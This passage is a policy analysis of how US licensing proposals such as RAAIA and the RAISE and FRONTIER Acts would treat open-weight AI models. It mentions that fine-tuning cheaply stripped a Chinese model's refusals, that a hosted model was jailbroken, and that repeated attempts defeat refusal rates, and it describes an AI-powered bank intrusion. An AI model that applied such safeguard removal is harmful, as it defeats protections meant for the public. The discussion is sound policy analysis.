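Several laws older than RAAIA already give the executive branch some power over frontier models, although RAAIA's critics compared it with a government that had none. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether the government could track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release without new legislation. They concluded that a complete licensing system would need Congress, and they thought presidents should not normally create one alone, but they found existing laws that could cover parts of it.

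| Existing law | What it allows | Their estimate of its use for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | licences for exporting goods, software and data | already in use, likely to grow |
| Defense Production Act | demands for information, priority contracts and control of resources | reasonably likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | economic sanctions in an emergency | already in use, may grow |
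| Federal funding conditions | safety rules for companies that take federal contracts | reasonably likely |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | seizing or shutting down electronic devices in a national emergency | unlikely |

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require reports on training and safety tests. Opponents argued that the law was meant to support production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues found that argument dubious. But the order only required information, and a president who used the same law to forbid a training run would have a much weaker legal case.

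In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, even though the law lets a president regulate imports during an emergency. A president who tried to license domestic AI training under the same law could expect a similarly narrow reading.

The forecast about export rules held up well, since those rules were the likely basis for the order against Anthropic two years later. That order restricted two models and set no standard for other developers to meet, so it is consistent with the conclusion that a full licensing system needs Congress. But it weakens Chilson's comparison, because Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A company that received such an order would have fewer grounds to sue than an applicant whose permit RAAIA's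 agency had refused.

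## What the proposals would mean for open-weight models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department was able to cut off access to Fable 5 with a letter sent three days after launch, because Anthropic had not published the model's weights. If Anthropic had published them at launch, the letter would have achieved very little, since anyone with a copy could have kept running the model. Most licensing proposals assume a developer that can obey such an order, so they fit hosted models, which customers reach over the internet, much better than open-weight ones.

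### What a developer gives up with the weights

The developer of a hosted model can keep meeting licence conditions for as long as people use the model. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, block users in a country or repair a safeguard. Anthropic repaired one by training a classifier to stop the jailbreak that Amazon had found. Because such a classifier is separate from the model, someone running a private copy of an open-weight model can leave it out.

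A developer can also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but that protection is cheap to remove. A joint report by the chairs of two House committees on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) gives the example of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the model's refusal rate was cut from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

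At the $2 an hour and 400 trillion operations a second assumed in the earlier examples, $4,400 buys about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 1/300 of RAAIA's 10²⁴ threshold, so none of the bills' compute thresholds would single out the person who removes the safeguards.

Even a 95% refusal rate protects much less when there is no host to close a user's account. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A host that closed the account after three attempts would limit that chance to 14%.

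In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) identified three problems specific to frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after deployment, and it is hard to stop capabilities from spreading. Publishing the weights makes all three worse. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after an open release, the developer can only warn people about it.

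### An open-weight model under RAAIA's rubric

RAAIA, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, would score every application to deploy a high-concern model. Mowshowitz went through the scoring factors and asked how an open-weight model could satisfy them.

| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable alignment | developer controls the version people use | anyone can train it away |
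| Tracing | accounts and logs | no record of use after the download |
| No use in places without adequate AI safety laws | developer can block a country | copies cross borders |
| No modifications that add risk | developer chooses what to allow | each user chooses |
| Monitoring and shutdown | developer can do both | developer can do neither |
| Speeding up AI research | depends on the model | depends on the model |
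| Surviving or spreading by itself | depends on the model | depends on the model |
| Weapons, hacking and other catastrophes | depends on the model | depends on the model |

By Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model would "utterly fail five out of eight" factors. If each factor were worth ten points and the model got full marks on the other three, it would average 3.75. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal, though he thought a developer might still be able to publish the source code or the training data.

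The bill's clause on open source requires officials to weigh the risk that an open-source system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" against the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". It also forbids automatic decisions, so officials would have to assess each system under the whole rubric. Open-source applicants would pay no fee. Mowshowitz found the clause laughable because no open-weight model could meet the bill's conditions, however fairly officials considered it.

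His argument is sound for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for RAAIA's high-concern tier as a whole, which a model can enter by scoring 80% on a single benchmark. Many such models would be harmless even with every safeguard removed, so it hardly matters that nobody can trace their users. Officials could use their discretion to approve these models, but only by giving little weight to five of the eight factors, and the clause does not specify when they may do so.

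RAAIA includes a better test for its highest tier, extremely high-concern systems. The agency would consider whether a system is "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction or to copy itself without human help. An open-weight model could in principle pass, because the test concerns what the weights can do, regardless of who holds them. Mowshowitz expects any system that belongs in that tier to fail. A less capable model might pass, especially if its developer had kept the relevant biology out of the training data.

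The permit to possess weights is a further obstacle, because under RAAIA the agency would score holders on whether they limit access to people with their own permits. Even if the agency let a developer publish a high-concern model, everyone who downloaded it would apparently need a permit, and using it without one would be a misdemeanor.

### Whether open projects would have to track their users

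In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson wrote that RAAIA would force open-source projects to identify and keep track of everyone who uses their models, and to make sure that each person has a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, replied that the bill would not make all open-source projects track their users. He pointed to the fee exemption and to regulators' duty to apply the rules fairly to open approaches.

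Green-Lowe is right about most projects, because RAAIA's two lower tiers don't require developers to identify their users. But neither of his two points answers Chilson's argument about high-concern models. The weights permit is scored partly on whether a developer knows its customers' real identities, so a project that doesn't know who its users are can lose points even if it pays no fee.

Chilson is more accurate about those models, though he treats a scoring factor as an absolute duty. The phrase he quotes also fits the rest of the open-source clause as Mowshowitz described it, which was as a test of whether a supposedly open system might be acceptable if it wasn't really open. A project could probably improve its chances by vetting the people who received its weights. It is also unclear who counts as a customer. Mowshowitz thought the term might mean only the holder of a deployment permit,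 in which case a project would have to identify the companies that offered its model but not their users.

Vetting recipients would not keep the weights contained for long. If a project approved 10,000 people and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

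### Fine-tuners, hosts, universities and downstream companies

Open-weight models have many more developers than hosted ones, because anyone can make a new version. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that by March 2026 people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Most are probably too small to interest a regulator. But if 1% counted as high-concern and each needed three permits, for training, weights and deployment, the agency would get 3,000 applications. At the workload assumed earlier, it would need about 490 judges for Qwen's derivatives alone.

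RAAIA does not make clear whether a fine-tuned version would inherit the original model's tier. A system is initially low-concern if its "final training run" used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone who spent $4,400 on fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards could argue that the fine-tuning was the final run. The agency would reply that the model's dangerous capabilities determine its tier. Users who guess wrong face prison, so the statute should settle the question.

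The California and New York laws add the compute used for fine-tuning and other modifications to the original compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Counting cumulatively could make a hobbyist a frontier developer for a small change to an enormous model. California's definition prevents that by covering only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, as summarized by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, counts the original run and any later "substantial modification", and calls anyone who has trained a model above the threshold a frontier developer. A startup that substantially modified a model already above 10²⁶ could therefore be a frontier developer, though it would escape the heavier duties unless it was also large. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had a simpler rule that exempted anyone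 who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

Under RAAIA, a website that distributes high-concern weights possesses them, so it would presumably also need a permit for each set. A cloud company that runs the models would need a permit for its hardware. A court could also make the original developer pay for harm caused by someone else's version of a model, because RAAIA makes liability joint and several and allows no open-source defence.

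RAAIA would excuse research projects from the fee but not from the permits. New York's RAISE Act goes further and exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That exemption does not cover independent researchers.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, campaigned against the RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. It predicted that the act would discourage open-source developers and the startups that build on their work, and it objected to fines of up to $30 million and to duties that covered distilled models. New York later cut the maximum fines to a tenth of that and limited the heavier duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which addressed much of the objection. Even a light duty can be a burden if it has no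 size threshold. An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires even open-source developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### How much risk an open release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging open release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some attack, and 2% of them succeed with existing tools. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds ten successful attacks a year. If a similar public model has already raised the rate to 2.9%, the new one adds only one.

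In 2024 researchers had measured very little of this. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* reports that the NTIA, the federal government's telecommunications agency, recommended collecting more evidence before restricting open models but did not rule out restrictions.

The evidence on capabilities has become much more worrying since then. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models, most of them open, at about 90% of the capabilities of American ones, but that figure is too vague to show how far behind they are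 in any particular skill.

The House chairs report that an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. The US standards agency, NIST, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

There is less evidence of actual harm. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. Finding that out would require testing whether the same attacker could have succeeded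 with older tools or with a jailbroken hosted model. Anthropic made that kind of comparison after the Fable jailbreak.

### What people gain from open weights

With open weights, researchers can run experiments that companies don't allow on the models they host. Ivanov, for instance, used open-weight models to study perplexity, which the leading companies generally don't let outsiders measure on arbitrary text. Without open models, outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures to judge a limit those companies proposed.

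Open weights also give businesses control over their data and their access to a model. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US-based infrastructure, where they handle roughly 80,000 customer conversations a day. It has not paid a Chinese developer and doesn't have to send those conversations to one. Anthropic's customers lost Fable for more than two weeks because of an order they had no part in. A company with its own copy of a model would have kept working, but this independence also makes open-weight models hard to regulate.

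Price is probably the main attraction of open models. Axios reports that Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less than leading American ones, and competition from cheap models limits what the large developers of hosted models can charge. Open models also carry risks for their users. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, a flaw that a company might not notice in ordinary testing.

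### Whether a US licence would only change the supplier

Evidence from the House investigation, which was not about licensing, helps test the claim that a US licence would only send customers to foreign suppliers. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) finds that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind Chinese ones in coding and in working as agents.

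If a licence applied only to American developers, most of these customers would hardly notice it. Airbnb already uses Qwen, and Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. DoorDash had 25 Chinese model families in significant use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses off Chinese models almost immediately. Switching from American models to Chinese ones should be about as easy. Refusing a licence to an American open-weight model that was no better than Alibaba's Qwen would therefore give Alibaba more customers without making anyone safer.

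A law like RAAIA, which also licenses possession and use, would reduce access among companies that obey it. Airbnb would need permits for any high-concern model it ran, wherever the developer was based. But enforcement would be uneven, because nobody has to tell the government about a download, and the attacker in South Korea would not have applied for a permit. The public learned which base model Composer 2 used only after an independent developer identified it.

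The case for licensing is stronger when a model is more dangerous than anything already public, because withholding it gives defenders time. Anthropic kept Mythos private from April, and Zhipu published a model with comparable hacking ability in September, so defenders had about five months to fix flaws before attackers could download anything as good. They would not have had that time if Anthropic had published the Mythos weights. Withholding an American model with the same abilities in October would have made almost no difference, at least against hacking. The same reasoning about substitutes led Larsen to set CAIP's 2023 threshold just above Llama 2.

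Foreign supply also depends partly on American policy. US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had copied American models' abilities through distillation on an industrial scale. If a licence made developers that host their models check customers more carefully, it might slow the development of the open models that would otherwise replace American ones. Beijing could also restrict supply. The House chairs mention reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some Chinese model licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If China stopped publishing its best weights, a US licensing requirement that would barely affect access to open models today could have a large effect.

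Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The initiative would increase the number of American open-weight models, but it would make little sense alongside a law that prevented its best model from getting a licence.

The White House has also favored American open models. In August it showed AI companies its voluntary framework for testing new models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework exempts American open-weight models. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing people familiar with the framework, said it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.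 The exemption does little harm while American open models lag behind. It would be backwards as a permanent rule, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Ways to narrow the rules

Legislators could reduce the burden on open-weight developers in several ways, which would affect different people.

| Remedy | Hobbyist fine-tuning a public model | Startup publishing a new model above the threshold | Very large developer publishing its best model | US company using a new Chinese model |
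|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt existing models | free, if derivatives are exempt | needs a licence | needs a licence | needs a licence if the law covers use |
| Set the threshold at the best public model | usually free | free unless its model is better | needs a licence if its model is better | free |
| Staged release | free | must wait | must wait | unaffected |
| Conditions on hosting | free on a home computer | can publish | can publish | its host must meet the conditions |
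| Duties only for very large spenders | free | free | covered | free |

**Exempting existing models** is the easiest remedy to defend, because nobody can recall the copies, and both Larsen's 2023 plan and RAAIA included it. But each month the exemption would cover a smaller share of the models in use, as people move to newer ones. The law would also have to specify how it treats derivatives. It could exempt a fine-tuned version unless tests showed that it was materially more dangerous than the original, which would keep most of Qwen's 100,000 derivatives exempt.

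**A moving threshold** could follow the best model that anyone can already download. Under this rule, American developers could have published models with similar hacking abilities without a licence after Zhipu's September release. The comparison would have to cover each danger separately, because a public model that is good at hacking does not make it safe to publish one that is good at designing viruses. During the 2023 argument over the Center for AI Policy's definition, one participant suggested lowering the threshold every year instead, and warned that the center's proposal would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

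**Staged release** would require a developer to host a model for some months before publishing the weights. Defenders could use the model first, and testers could try to remove its safeguards as an attacker would. If testers spent $44,000, ten times the amount in the Zhipu example, that would be about 0.3% of the training budget of the company with 2,000 rented chips. The agency could then compare the modified model with the best one already public and refuse publication only if it was clearly more dangerous. An open-weight developer could meet this condition, unlike most of RAAIA's. But the wait would put the developer at a commercial disadvantage. If foreign equivalents appear within five months, as Zhipu's did, an American developer that waited six months would release its weights after its competitor.

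**Conditions on hosting** would put the duties on cloud companies and other firms that run open models for customers. These firms could check identities, keep logs and refuse dangerous requests, much as developers do for models they host themselves. The conditions would cover Chinese models without requiring anything of their developers, but anyone with enough chips could avoid them by running the models themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips. Leaving enough working memory to run it would take about 16, or roughly $500,000 of hardware.

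**Limiting duties to very large spenders** would exempt most open-weight developers. Under RAIA's $1 billion floor, a small company could publish weights without a permit, while a larger one would need approval for a similar model. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, but its temporary suspensions would have little effect on an open-weight model. The Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop offering the model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using their copies.
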